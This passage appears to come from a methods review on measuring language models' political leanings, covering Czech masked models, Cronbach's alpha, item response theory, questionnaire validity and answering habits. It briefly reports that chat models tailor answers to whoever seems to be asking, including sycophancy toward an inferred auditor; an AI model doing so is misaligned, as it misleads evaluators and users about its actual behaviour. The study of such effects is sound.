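| RobeCzech | 3.3 / 3.4 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 3.0 / 3.1 | 3.3 / 3.2 |
| Czert | 3.2 / 3.1 | 2.7 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 2.7 | 3.2 / 3.2 |
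| FERNET News | 3.7 / 3.4 | 2.8 / 3.1 | 3.5 / 3.0 | 3.8 / 3.1 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3.5 / 3.6 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 3.8 / 3.9 | 3.9 / 3.8 |
| Slavic BERT | 3.0 / 3.1 | 3.2 / 3.0 | 3.9 / 3.9 | 3.5 / 3.7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 3.3 / 3.3 | 3.2 / 3.2 | 3.3 / 3.3 | 4.1 / 4.1 |

In the survey, men scored half a point higher than women on anti-authoritarianism, and no model reproduced that gap. For five of the six models, changing the speaker's gender changed no score by more than 0.2. For FERNET News it changed scores by up to 0.7, but the anti-authoritarianism score was higher for women. The researchers suspect that FERNET News was unstable because it had the least training data.

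On cultural liberalism, every model scored below the survey average of 3.9, by 0.7 to 1.6 points. A model whose ratings averaged 3 for no political reason would also score well below 3.9, so this result needs no political explanation, although it looks like a leaning to the right. On economic equity, the models scored above the survey average of 3.1, which looks like a leaning to the left, except that FERNET News matched the average for masculine sentences.

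The second is a little harder to dismiss, since all six models were above the midpoint on economic equity, but it is at most a hint of a lean in that direction. If each model had an even chance of landing on either side, all six would land on the same side about once in 32 times. The chance of this happening on at least one of the four dimensions is about one in eight. The models also aren't independent, because the developers of Slavic BERT started from Multilingual BERT.

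Multilingual BERT had the most extreme scores overall, at least about half a point from the midpoint on every dimension. According to Al Ali and Libovický, it was also the worst of the six models at Czech. A model that handles Czech badly is unlikely to have the firmest political views, so distance from the midpoint is poor evidence here of how firm a model's views are.

### Why an average near 3 was no sign of moderation

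Suppose that political content makes no difference to a model. The departure *err* for a political statement is then one more random draw from the same bell curve as the departures for pizza and tea. *Φ(err/σ)* is the share of the curve below that draw, and a random draw is as likely to fall in the lowest tenth of the curve as in any other tenth. *P* is therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the ratings are spread evenly between 1 and 5. Their average is 3, and their standard deviation is

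*(5 − 1)/√12 = 1.15*

Compare two invented sets of ratings on an eight-statement scale:

| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2.8, 2.9, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Scattered | 1.3, 1.8, 2.4, 2.9, 3.2, 3.7, 4.2, 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

Both sets would have the same published score of 3.0. The first set describes somebody with lukewarm views on everything. The second doesn't describe a position on the dimension, because the rating of any particular statement can't be inferred from the average.

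The Czech models mostly resembled the second set. Six models, four dimensions and two genders gave 48 standard deviations, and 29 of them were 1.2 or more. On several dimensions, the individual ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5. The researchers concluded that they "were unable to find any systematic perceived political values in the models". XLM-RoBERTa's ratings on anti-authoritarianism were among the exceptions, with an average of 3.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. Alone, that result would look like a moderate position, but with so many short scales, one or two low standard deviations are to be expected from noise.

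Some standard deviations were too large for pure noise. RobeCzech and Czert both reached 1.7 on anti-authoritarianism, close to the maximum of about 2 that occurs when half the ratings are 1 and half are 5, so their ratings must have clustered at both ends of the scale. Two possible causes are unrelated to authority. The first is a general tilt towards "agrees", which gives high scores on ordinary statements and low scores on reverse-keyed ones. The second is that political statements are longer and more varied than remarks about pizza, so they depart from the line by more than *σ* allows for.

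The comparison with people exaggerates the contrast. The researchers averaged the answers to each question over all respondents before calculating the survey's standard deviations, which were 0.5 to 0.8. Averaging removes individual quirks, but each model's ratings still include its own. If question averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, and a typical person's answers depart from them by 1.0 (an invented figure), that person's answers would have a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 1.0²) = 1.17. An ordinary Czech's answers could therefore look as scattered as noise. A fair test would compute the standard deviation separately for each respondent and see where the models fall among them.

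The scores are noisy in the sense that they mostly reflect how particular sentences happen to be worded. They don't change from run to run, because the probabilities are fixed, so repeating the measurement would give Czert 2.7 again.

### The people in the benchmark

The survey came from *Le Petit Machiavellian Prince*, which compared people with and without a toxoplasmosis infection and so did not need a cross-section of the Czech population. Of the 2,315 people who answered online, 1,848 (80%) were women. Ellwood reports that the sample included only people who had been tested for toxoplasmosis and could give the result. Doctors test for the infection during pregnancy, so women are more likely to know their result, and the sample probably contains too many mothers. Al Ali and Libovický nevertheless describe the survey as representative. They compared the models only with the uninfected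 respondents.

The later survey by Flegr and colleagues gives a rough check on the effect of the testing requirement. It also included people who didn't know their infection status, and only 16% of the women and 6% of the men knew theirs. The uninfected group, mostly women, averaged 2.99 on tribalism and 3.16 on anti-authoritarianism. All women in the survey, tested or not, averaged 2.91 and 3.11. On the other two dimensions, the two groups' averages differed by at most 0.02. Limiting the sample to tested people therefore probably had little effect on the averages.

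Recruitment is a bigger worry, because both surveys used volunteers. Flegr and colleagues advertised theirs on Facebook and Twitter, and collected the earlier data in 2016–2018 the same way. They remark that before the war in Ukraine, tribalism was very unpopular among the altruistic people who complete their long, unpaid questionnaires. These people may well also be more culturally liberal than the general population. The gap between the models and the survey respondents on cultural liberalism, the largest in the study, could therefore be partly due to how the respondents were recruited.

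The benchmark also changed between the two surveys. Men's average on anti-authoritarianism fell from 3.8 to 3.38, and women's average on tribalism fell from 3.2 to 2.91. Opinion may have changed, or different people may have volunteered. Either way, we can learn very little about a model from a gap of 0.3 between it and the first survey.

### What the representativeness score hides

To summarize the comparison in one number, the study used a measure of representativeness:

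*2 × the smaller of (share of survey answers below the model's rating, share above it)*

If 30% of answers are lower than the model's rating and 70% are higher, the result is 0.6. A model at the exact median gets 1, and a model outside the range of answers gets 0. The measure has the advantage of accounting for how opinion is distributed, because a distance of half a point lowers the score more where people mostly agree than where their answers vary widely.

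However, the representativeness score uses only the model's average, so it doesn't distinguish scattered ratings from moderate ones. On tribalism, Czert scored 0.98 for women and 0.91 for men, the same scores as the survey's own averages, but its ratings had standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.5. A reader who saw only the representativeness score would conclude that Czert models Czech feeling about the nation very well.

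A model whose ratings are noise centred on 3 scores well where the public's median is also near 3, and badly elsewhere. RobeCzech had almost the same rating on anti-authoritarianism for both genders (3.0 and 3.1), but its representativeness was 0.67 for women and 0.18 for men, because the men in the survey were further from the midpoint. The researchers acknowledge that most such differences come from the survey and not from the models. The measure also doesn't show whether a model's rating was too high or too low. On women's anti-authoritarianism, Czert scored 0.20 because its rating was too authoritarian, while Slavic BERT scored 0.26 because its rating was not authoritarian enough.

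### How far the result applies to chat models

The study tested six small models with one sentence template. Its abstract goes beyond both the conclusion quoted earlier and the evidence in claiming that models of this size do not show systematic alignment with political values. The template describes what an unnamed woman or man said, which is an indirect way to measure a model's own tendencies, and another wording might have worked better. The study also has no positive control, such as checking that the method rates "the earth is round" above "the earth is flat". Without one, readers cannot tell whether the method failed or the models have no political values. Feng and colleagues' experiment with RoBERTa suggests that masked models can acquire a political tendency if their training favours it strongly enough.

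Today's chat models usually answer questionnaires more consistently. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models a 40-item questionnaire on ten basic values, such as benevolence and power. On average, the value an item was about explained 53% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 23% if the items had been grouped at random. Only one model, GPT-OSS 20B, fell below the random level. Across four pairs of models, the figure was 42% for the base models and 61% for the versions trained to follow instructions. None of the items were about politics as such, but the pattern in the Czech models, whose ratings were unrelated to the value in question, is clearly not typical of chat models.

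Models can give consistent answers for reasons other than stable values, though. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make it harder to recognize what they measured, instruction training no longer increased consistency. They also measured the probability that models assigned to ready-made replies to everyday requests, after human raters had linked each reply to particular values. Replies expressing the same value scored no more alike than random groups of replies. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reports an average correlation between items of 0.61 on personality and risk questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items, and close to zero on balanced ones, which is the pattern a habit of agreeing would produce.

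Consistency also varies by topic. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), every model tested gave answers on the same side to four questions about whether men are superior to women. GPT-3.5 Turbo split evenly on four questions about religious belief and on two about the importance of democracy, while the other models did not. So few questions prove little about any of the topics, but the differences are a reason to look at the spread for each dimension separately.

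*Incoherent Values?* (2026) found that models with more parameters were not reliably more consistent. It varied statements in graded steps and tested whether the preferences of 16 models moved in one direction along with them. Small Mistral and Llama models did about as well as a reasoning version of GPT-5.4. Across all 16 models, preferences moved strictly in one direction in only 58% of cases. Most of the violations must have been slight, because a pattern that only rises or only falls still accounted for 93% of the variation.

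The closest modern counterpart to the Czech result comes from Debevc and colleagues, who gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 chat models in 14 languages. They reversed the order of the options and the answer keys in turn and averaged the results, to cancel out any preference for the first option or the letter A. A model that ignores the statements would then score at the centre of the compass. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored exactly as such a model would on both axes in every condition. Larger models scored away from the centre, mostly towards the libertarian left.

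The spread of ratings would not have exposed the problem, because Debevc and colleagues used expected scores. After the averaging, a model that always picks the first option has half its probability on "strongly disagree" and half on "strongly agree". Its expected score is midway between the two on every statement, with no spread, so it looks like a perfectly consistent moderate. If a researcher instead recorded single answers that a model picked at random from five options, the ratings would have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The spread that indicates noise therefore depends on how the researcher turned answers into numbers.

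Asking the model to play a role is a more general check. Debevc and colleagues had each model answer as a supporter of each corner of the compass. If a model stays at the centre in every role, it is probably not using the content of the statements. If its score moves towards the assigned corner, the model can at least tell what the statements mean politically, so a midpoint score with no role assigned is worth interpreting.

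## Checking that the statements measure one thing, and that there are enough of them

Averaging eight answers into one score makes sense only if the eight statements have something in common. The widely scattered ratings of the Czech models suggested that, for those models, the statements did not. With many respondents, researchers can check this more directly by measuring internal consistency, the degree to which answers to a scale's statements rise and fall together. If people who want higher taxes on the rich also tend to want stronger trade unions, their answers to the two statements probably reflect a shared attitude.

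### Cronbach's alpha

Researchers usually measure internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha. Suppose a scale has *k* statements, with answers standardized to a variance of 1 and a correlation of *r* between any two of them. Alpha is the expected correlation between respondents' totals on this scale and their totals on a second scale of *k* other statements on the same subject, with the same correlations.

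The variance of a total is the sum of the *k* variances and the *k*(*k* − 1) covariances between different statements, or *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*. The covariance between the two totals is *k*²*r*, because each statement on one scale correlates at *r* with each statement on the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

*α = k²r / (k + k(k − 1)r) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

If the average correlation between statements, *r*, is 0.2, Cronbach's alpha is 0.8/1.6 = 0.50 for four statements, 1.6/2.4 = 0.67 for eight and 3.2/4.0 = 0.80 for 16. Researchers conventionally ask for an alpha of at least 0.70, which would take ten statements at this correlation.

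For answers that nobody has standardized, *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) gives the more general form

*α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ_X²)*

where *σᵢ²* is the variance of statement *i* and *σ_X²* the variance of the total. If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is zero.

A respectable alpha doesn't prove that a scale measures one thing. Suppose four statements about taxes correlate at 0.5 with one another, four about sexual morality do the same, and the two groups are unrelated. The average correlation over all 28 pairs is 0.21, and alpha is 0.69. That is slightly higher than the alpha for eight statements that all correlate at 0.2, even though the total score mixes two separate attitudes. The problem would be easy to see in the table of correlations between statements, so the table is worth looking at before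 computing alpha.

### The error of a short average

Alpha describes differences between respondents. Someone who is measuring a single model also needs the standard error of its average. If the statements on a scale resemble a random draw from all the statements that could have gone into it, and the model's answers have a standard deviation of *s* across the *k* statements, then

*SE = s/√k*

The largest standard deviations among the Czech models were about 1.7. With eight statements, roughly the average number for PI34, this gives a standard error of 0.60. A 95% interval reaches about 1.2 points to either side of the average, so it covers more than half of the range from 1 to 5.

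| Statements | Alpha if *r* = 0.2 | Standard error if *s* = 1.7 | Standard error if *s* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Halving the error takes four times as many statements. Repeating the same eight statements a thousand times doesn't reduce this error, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model answers those eight.

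Comparisons between two models are less uncertain if both answered the same statements, because a statement that is unusually easy to accept raises both scores. The researcher can subtract one model's answer from the other's on each statement, then divide the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of statements. This gives the standard error of the gap between the two averages. With eight statements and a standard deviation of 0.8, it is 0.28.

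Some published intervals leave this error out. Einwiller and colleagues calculated theirs for the closed answers by resampling repeated runs. They kept the statements fixed, reasoning that earlier researchers had already validated that each set covers its construct sufficiently. This is reasonable for a reader who wants to know how a model does on those 15 questionnaires. A reader who takes the result as a measure of authoritarianism in general should expect more uncertainty, especially since the sets were validated on people.

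The Political Compass Test has fewer statements on its economic axis than on its social axis, so its economic scores vary more when answers are random, by about as much as the difference in length predicts. According to Debevc and colleagues, the language, the wording of instructions and the answer format also add variance for most models. A score from running the test once may therefore be much less reliable than it looks, particularly under greedy decoding.

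### Statements that are too alike

The easiest way to raise alpha is to ask the same thing in different words. Eight rewordings of "The state should narrow the gap between high and low incomes" might correlate at 0.7 with one another, which gives an alpha of 0.95. But the scale would not cover public services, working conditions or inherited wealth.

The loss can be worked out under simple assumptions. Say that economic equity is a broad attitude that accounts for 20% of the variation in answers to any statement about it, so each statement correlates at √0.2 = 0.45 with the attitude. The total of *k* statements then correlates with the attitude at

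*k√0.2 / √(k + k(k − 1)r)*

Eight statements on different topics correlate with one another at 0.2, which gives an alpha of 0.67, and their total correlates at 0.82 with the broad attitude to economic equity. The eight rewordings are a much worse measure of that attitude, despite their higher alpha of 0.95. Their total correlates with it at only 0.52, because most of what they share is an opinion about income gaps.

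Near-duplicates also make the standard error look too small. A model tends to answer them alike, so *s* shrinks, although the eight answers contain little more information than one. Researchers can guard against this by listing the topics that the definition covers and giving each one or two statements before calculating any statistics. On a short scale that covers a broad construct, an alpha above 0.9 is a reason to check the statements for near-duplicates.

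### When the respondents are language models

Alpha can be calculated only when respondents' answers differ. If a single model always gives the same answers, they have no variance, so alpha is undefined.

Treating repeated runs as respondents doesn't solve the problem. If each statement starts a new conversation, the random variation in answers to one statement is independent of the variation in answers to the others, so the correlations between statements are zero apart from chance. Alpha is too, even for a model that firmly supports equality in every answer. If each run is a whole questionnaire in one conversation, earlier answers influence later ones, and alpha can be high for that reason alone.

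Other researchers have one model answer as many different people. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) gave six models demographically varied personas and a questionnaire on abortion stigma. Five of the models reached an alpha of at least 0.70 on all four subscales. Alpha generally fell a little after the researchers removed the differences between demographic groups, so part of the consistency came from how the models portrayed those groups. Gemma 4B gave nearly the same answers for every persona on one subscale, which left its alpha for that subscale undefined.

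High consistency among personas can even be a fault. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. The simulated employees were too coherent and varied too little. The standard deviation of answers within one respondent was 0.79, compared with 1.19 for the real employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that such answers make internal consistency look better than the human data would justify. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* suggests that a model is probably producing stereotypes if alpha is high because the statements correlate strongly while answers to each statement vary less than they do among people. A persona described as a conservative farmer will then give the conservative answer every time, which few real farmers would do.

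The remaining option is to use different models as respondents. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) obtained alphas from 0.93 to 0.97 with a questionnaire designed for language models. Scores from repeated runs correlated at 0.965 or more. The researchers point out that these runs used the same 25 models, so the stability doesn't show that the questionnaire's factors would reappear in a new set of models.

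Alpha calculated across models describes how models differ, but many models learned from much the same text, and developers often train several models with the same methods. Five models from one company are therefore far from independent respondents. If the company trained all five to reject statements about surveillance and about drugs, answers on the two subjects will correlate across models because of that one training decision.

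Most chat models give similar political answers, and correlations shrink when respondents cluster. If two scales correlate at 0.6 in a varied group, and the models' scores on one scale have half that group's standard deviation, the expected correlation among the models is 0.35. But a single model far from the cluster can produce a high correlation almost by itself.

For the same reasons, a questionnaire's published alpha, which usually comes from people, doesn't carry over to models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, finds evidence that the same instrument measures different properties in people and in models. A good alpha also isn't evidence of validity, because a habit of agreeing with the statements could produce one too. *MindShift* (2025) nevertheless concluded that the MMPI, a long clinical personality questionnaire, is a valid test of language models'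 personality, partly because it found alphas of about 0.8 when models took it.

### Item response theory

Alpha is a single number for a whole scale. Item response theory estimates how each statement works. In its two-parameter model, the probability that a respondent at position *θ* on the dimension agrees with statement *i* is

*P = exp(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)) / (1 + exp(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))*

The difficulty *bᵢ* is the position at which a respondent is equally likely to agree or disagree. On an economic equity scale, "The rich should pay slightly more tax" would have a low difficulty and "The state should own all large companies" a high one. The discrimination *aᵢ* is how sharply the probability of agreeing changes around that position. With a discrimination of 2, a respondent one unit above the difficulty agrees with probability 0.88, and a respondent one unit below it agrees with probability 0.12. With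 a discrimination of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so an answer gives much less information about the respondent's position.

A statement's difficulty matters for chat models because a statement they all accept can't distinguish between them. If most models lean left, a useful economic equity scale needs some statements on which moderate and firm egalitarians disagree.

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), Wachter, Radloff and colleagues applied item response theory to 105 statements about American politics. They based the statements on political scientists' usual division between economic and social conservatism, and covered 17 topics such as taxation, welfare and gun rights. Eight experts and peers judged whether each statement was valid, needed rewording or should be removed.

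The researchers tested three versions each of GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.2 1B: the released model, one further trained to be liberal, and one further trained to be conservative. Each version responded to every statement 105 times in free text, and another language model classified each response as a refusal or one of four levels of agreement. The researchers then fitted the two-parameter statistical model to the refusals and a related model, which allows for several ordered answers, to the levels of agreement.

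The released GPT-3.5 refused to answer 92.6% of the time and the released Llama 55.0%, while the partisan versions refused between 0.4% and 12.6%. Refusals had the highest discrimination on a statement that put opportunities for economic growth ahead of economic equality. When the models did answer, the two statements that best separated left from right were that everyone should get state-funded healthcare and that the free market gives businesses enough incentive to pursue the greater good.

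Both released models scored between the versions of them trained to be liberal and those trained to be conservative. Wachter and colleagues conclude that such models are less ideologically biased than earlier studies suggested. The models' refusal rates do show that forced choice hides a great deal of avoidance, but the evidence about the direction of their answers is much weaker, because GPT-3.5 answered only about eight of the 105 statements in an average run. A score between the liberal and conservative versions also need not be at the political centre.

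The estimates for individual statements depend heavily on these six model versions. Wachter and colleagues wanted at least five respondents per statement and reached 630 respondents by counting every run separately, but these were repeated runs of the same six versions. In this study, a statement has high discrimination if partisan training changed the answers to it, but it might still be useless for telling two ordinary chat models apart.

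Several statements are also near-duplicates. For example, one says that divorce should be discouraged, and another says that the state should have policies to discourage it. Item response theory assumes that answers to different statements are unrelated among respondents at the same position, and pairs like this violate that assumption. Economic and social statements also share one score. Wachter and colleagues accept this as a simplification for a pilot study, but it again puts people like the dockworker in the middle.

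Their key seems to contain a few mistakes. It treats two statements as left-wing: that people with higher incomes should have more comfortable access to state-funded healthcare, and that migrants who are allowed to stay should be grateful. It also doesn't reverse the score for a statement that the government should give everyone similar opportunities to improve their economic position. Item response theory can help find these errors, because a statement keyed in the wrong direction will usually get a negative discrimination. If no model has been fitted to the scale, a negative correlation between a statement and the total of the others is the same warning sign.

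### Comparing three questionnaires

Answers to the statements in one questionnaire may correlate and still measure something other than the trait it is labelled with. Comparing results across questionnaires by different makers tests this more strictly. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the Political Compass Test and two other web questionnaires, SapplyValues (46 statements on economics, authority and cultural progressivism) and 8Values (70 statements on economics, diplomacy, civil liberty and social progress).

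Each model answered each questionnaire ten times with the same prompt, at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers submitted the answers to the official scoring pages. Twenty-five of the 26 models scored in the libertarian-left quarter of the compass, while Command R scored slightly on the authoritarian side. Differences between models accounted for 88% to 96% of the variance, depending on the axis, and differences between repeated runs of the same model accounted for the rest.

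The researchers then checked convergent and discriminant validity with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of the correlations between each pair of axes. The table below shows the published correlations beside correlations based on the 26 models' average scores, most of them recalculated here from the published averages. A positive number means the two axes agree in direction, with libertarian answers matched to progressive ones.

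| Axes | Published matrix | Averages of 26 models |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass economic, 8Values economic | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Political Compass economic, SapplyValues economic | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 8Values economic, SapplyValues economic | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Political Compass social, SapplyValues authority | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Political Compass social, SapplyValues progressivism | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Political Compass social, 8Values authority | 0.74 | 0.82 |
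| Political Compass social, 8Values progress | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 8Values authority, SapplyValues authority | −0.19 | 0.08 |
| 8Values authority, 8Values progress | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the three questionnaires measure economic views consistently, and that the social axis of the Political Compass Test reflects cultural progressivism more than authority.

The two columns differ because the published matrix apparently comes not from the 26 models but from another part of the study, in which seven other models took each questionnaire once under each of ten opening questions, giving 70 rows of data. The published *p*-value for the correlation of 0.72 is about 10⁻¹¹, which is roughly what 70 rows would give, whereas 26 models would give about 10⁻⁵. Ten runs of the same model are nearly identical, so the 70 rows contain little more information than seven independent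 data points. With seven independent points, the 95% interval around 0.72 runs from about −0.1 to 0.96, and the one around 0.03 from about −0.7 to 0.8, so we can't conclude that the two correlations differ.

One model probably explains most of the strong agreement on economics. Among the seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 3.0 on the economic axis of the compass, while the others averaged between −2.5 and −6.3, so it accounts for almost three-quarters of the variance. Any three questionnaires that place this model on the right and the others on the left will correlate strongly. Among the 26 models, the outlier is Grok 4, and removing it lowers the three economic correlations in the right-hand column from 0.71, 0.53 and 0.60 to 0.60, 0.37 and 0.38. The economic axes still agree, but they would not rank the left-leaning models in the same order.

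Some of the agreement also arises because the questionnaires share statements. The compass's economy page includes "The freer the market, the freer the people" and the socialist slogan about giving according to ability and receiving according to need, and both appear almost word for word in 8Values. The compass and SapplyValues both include a statement that land should not be a commodity. This overlap raises correlations in the same way as near-duplicates within a scale, so researchers should remove shared statements before testing convergent validity.

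The conclusion about the social axis has a different problem, which is that the correlation of 0.03 holds only for the authority scale of SapplyValues. The same axis correlates at 0.74 with the authority scale of 8Values, slightly more than with either measure of progress. The averages of the 26 models show the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.82 for 8Values authority. The two authority scales hardly correlate with each other. It is therefore more likely that the SapplyValues authority scale is the outlier than that the Political Compass Test fails to pick up authority.

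There are several possible reasons. Twenty-five of the 26 models scored within 2.6 points of one another on the SapplyValues authority scale, which leaves little variation to correlate with other scores. The scale was also the least stable when the opening question changed. The model accounted for 73% of its variance, compared with 96% or more for every other axis. And at least six of its 15 statements concern the size of the state, such as "The smaller the government, the freer the people." A model that favours public services will reject this statement and score as more authoritarian, even if it dislikes obedience and harsh punishment. Grok 4, which had the least egalitarian economic score on 8Values, was by far the least authoritarian model on SapplyValues. But authority and economic scores were nearly unrelated among the other 25 models, so the size of the state can't be the whole explanation.

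In a smaller experiment in the same study, Sakhawat and colleagues compared two Llama 3 models with their base versions, and the results also count against the progressivism reading. In the 70B model, training to follow instructions raised the SapplyValues progressivism score from −3.1 to 2.8. If the compass's social axis measured progressivism, the model's score on it should have moved in the libertarian direction, but it moved towards authority, from −4.3 to −2.7. The 8Values liberty score also fell, from 56.6 to 51.2. The 8B model's scores changed in the same directions. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two models, and base models often answer such questionnaires almost at random.

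The social axis may not measure authority alone. It contains many statements about sex, religion and family life, and it correlates almost as strongly with the 8Values progress scale as with the 8Values authority scale. Those two scales correlate at 0.86 among the 26 models, so these questionnaires barely separate authority from progress in the models tested. To find out which one the axis measures, researchers would need models that combine traditional morality with a dislike of authority, or the reverse. They could try to create such models by further training, which Wachter and colleagues used to make liberal and conservative versions.

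Other figures in the study need similar care. An appendix reports an average correlation of 0.82 between axes for the same construct and describes all these correlations as significant, but the seven such pairs in the published matrix average 0.59. Closed models scored 4.5 on progressivism, compared with 2.6 for open-weight models. The *t* statistic of 12.5 for this difference treats repeated runs as separate observations. Counting each model once would reduce it to about 4, which still indicates a clear difference. The researchers also argue that the four dimensions of 8Values separate groups of models better than the two of the compass. This is true when they divide the models into two groups, but the compass does better for every number of groups from three to nine.

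Finally, Sakhawat and colleagues describe the scores as largely stable across prompts, since the wording of the opening question accounted for less than 2% of the variance on every axis in their main results. They tested ten versions of that question, such as "What is your view on the following proposition", and kept the rest of the long prompt the same. They deliberately left the statements unchanged because rewording a standard questionnaire would require new evidence that it is valid. Their test therefore supports the claim that a model gives similar answers to these statements however one introduces them, but it doesn't show that other statements on the same subject would produce similar scores.

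A researcher who knows the scoring key can use the existing statements to test whether each scale is good enough to rank models. The researcher splits the scale into two halves with similar topics and equal numbers of reverse-keyed statements, then scores every model on both. If the halves put the models in different orders, the full scale is too short or too mixed to rank them.

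## Ruling out answering habits and guesses about who is asking

A long, consistent scale can still measure an answering habit. A model that agrees with whatever it reads, or always picks the first option, gets a stable score that looks like a political position. Researchers can usually detect these habits by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the options. Chat models also adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking, which is a harder problem.

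### Agreeing with everything

People may show acquiescence because they are reluctant to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire. Chat models could acquire it in training, because human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with their own views.

A hypothetical authoritarianism scale has eight statements, each answered from 1 to 5. Agreement counts as authoritarian on all eight in the one-way version, while the balanced version has four reverse-keyed statements, on which disagreement counts as authoritarian.

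| Respondent | One-way score | Balanced score | Average answer on the balanced scale, before keying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 4 to everything | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Has mildly authoritarian views | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Answers 3 to everything | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

On the one-way scale, a model that agrees with everything looks authoritarian. On the balanced scale it looks moderate, which is no more accurate. Only the last column exposes the habit, because someone who answers by content agrees with about as much as they reject. In general, if a habit raises every answer by *h* points, a scale with *k₊* ordinary and *k₋* reverse-keyed statements shifts by

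*h(k₊ − k₋) / (k₊ + k₋)*

The check works best with pairs of strict opposites, such as "Courts should punish burglars more harshly" and "Courts should punish burglars less harshly". A sensible person might agree with both statements in a looser pair.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts in several wordings. One wording named two options, such as "valid" and "void". Others asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, but concluded that in English the models were biased towards answering "no", whether that meant agreement or disagreement.

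The English counts suggest a different conclusion. A consistent model that says "yes" to one of the last two questions says "no" to the other, so on average 50% of its answers to the two should be "yes".

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
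| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Four of the five models said "yes" too often, as acquiescence would predict. Braun compared how often each model answered "no" to the "disagree" question with how often it had picked the second option in the neutral wording. But "no" here means not disagreeing that the clause is valid, which matches the first option. Compared with how often each model had picked the first option, "no" became rarer in all five. This is only moderate evidence of a habit of agreeing, because the models may also have misinterpreted the negation, and legal questions are a poor substitute for political ones.

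Corrections borrowed from human surveys are risky. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested models for five known response biases and found no model that matched people on all five. The models' answers also changed significantly after edits unrelated to those biases.

### Whether agreement could explain the left-libertarian result

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded the Political Compass Test by hand. They judged agreement to be right-wing on 36 of the 62 statements, left-wing on 20 and non-political on six. They scored answers from −2 (left) to 2 (right), with a plain "agree" worth one point, so a model that answered "agree" throughout would score

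*(36 − 20)/62 = 0.26*

A model that agreed with every item would score 0.26, which is right of centre, while the six models tested scored between −1.23 and −0.42. Automatic agreement therefore can't explain the usual left-of-centre result, and would partly hide it. If a model that would otherwise score −1.2 answered "agree" automatically a fifth of the time, its score would be 0.8 × (−1.2) + 0.2 × 0.26 = −0.91.

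Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the imbalance strengthens the case for a left lean. This holds if a model tends to agree with items, but a model could also tend to reject them. Answering "strongly disagree" to every item gives a score of −0.52, which is further left than Llama 4 Maverick's −0.42.

By Debevc and colleagues' coding, agreement is right-wing on 11 economic statements and left-wing on 10, so always agreeing or always disagreeing barely moves the economic score. Agreement is authoritarian on 25 social statements, such as that discipline is the most important thing for children to learn, and libertarian on 10, so a model that rejects everything looks libertarian. Debevc and colleagues describe the social score of a model that always strongly disagrees as authoritarian, but this appears to be a sign error. A habit of disagreeing, or of picking the first option when that is "strongly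 disagree", could therefore explain some of the libertarian lean that models usually show, but hardly any of the left-wing lean.

Debevc and colleagues also counted how many of a model's most probable answers were left-wing or libertarian. On the social axis, a model that gives the same answer to every statement could score as high as 72% libertarian. To correct for this, they computed the share separately for statements where agreement is libertarian and statements where it is authoritarian, then averaged the two, which gives such a model 50%. After the correction, Gemma 3 27B still gave the left-wing answer to 71% of economic statements and the libertarian answer to 70% of social ones, compared with 67% and 69% for Qwen 3 32B. The larger models therefore still leaned left and libertarian, although nearly a third of their answers pointed the other way.

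### The place, the letter and the middle

A model can give an option extra probability because it comes first or because its label is "A". Suppose a model agrees with a statement with probability 0.70 when "agree" is listed first and 0.50 when it is listed last. If first place raises the probability as much as last place lowers it, the average, 0.60, is the better estimate of how likely the model would be to agree without this habit, and half the difference, 0.10, is the size of the habit. Reversing the letters separately from the options, as Debevc and colleagues did, also removes the effect of a preference for a letter.

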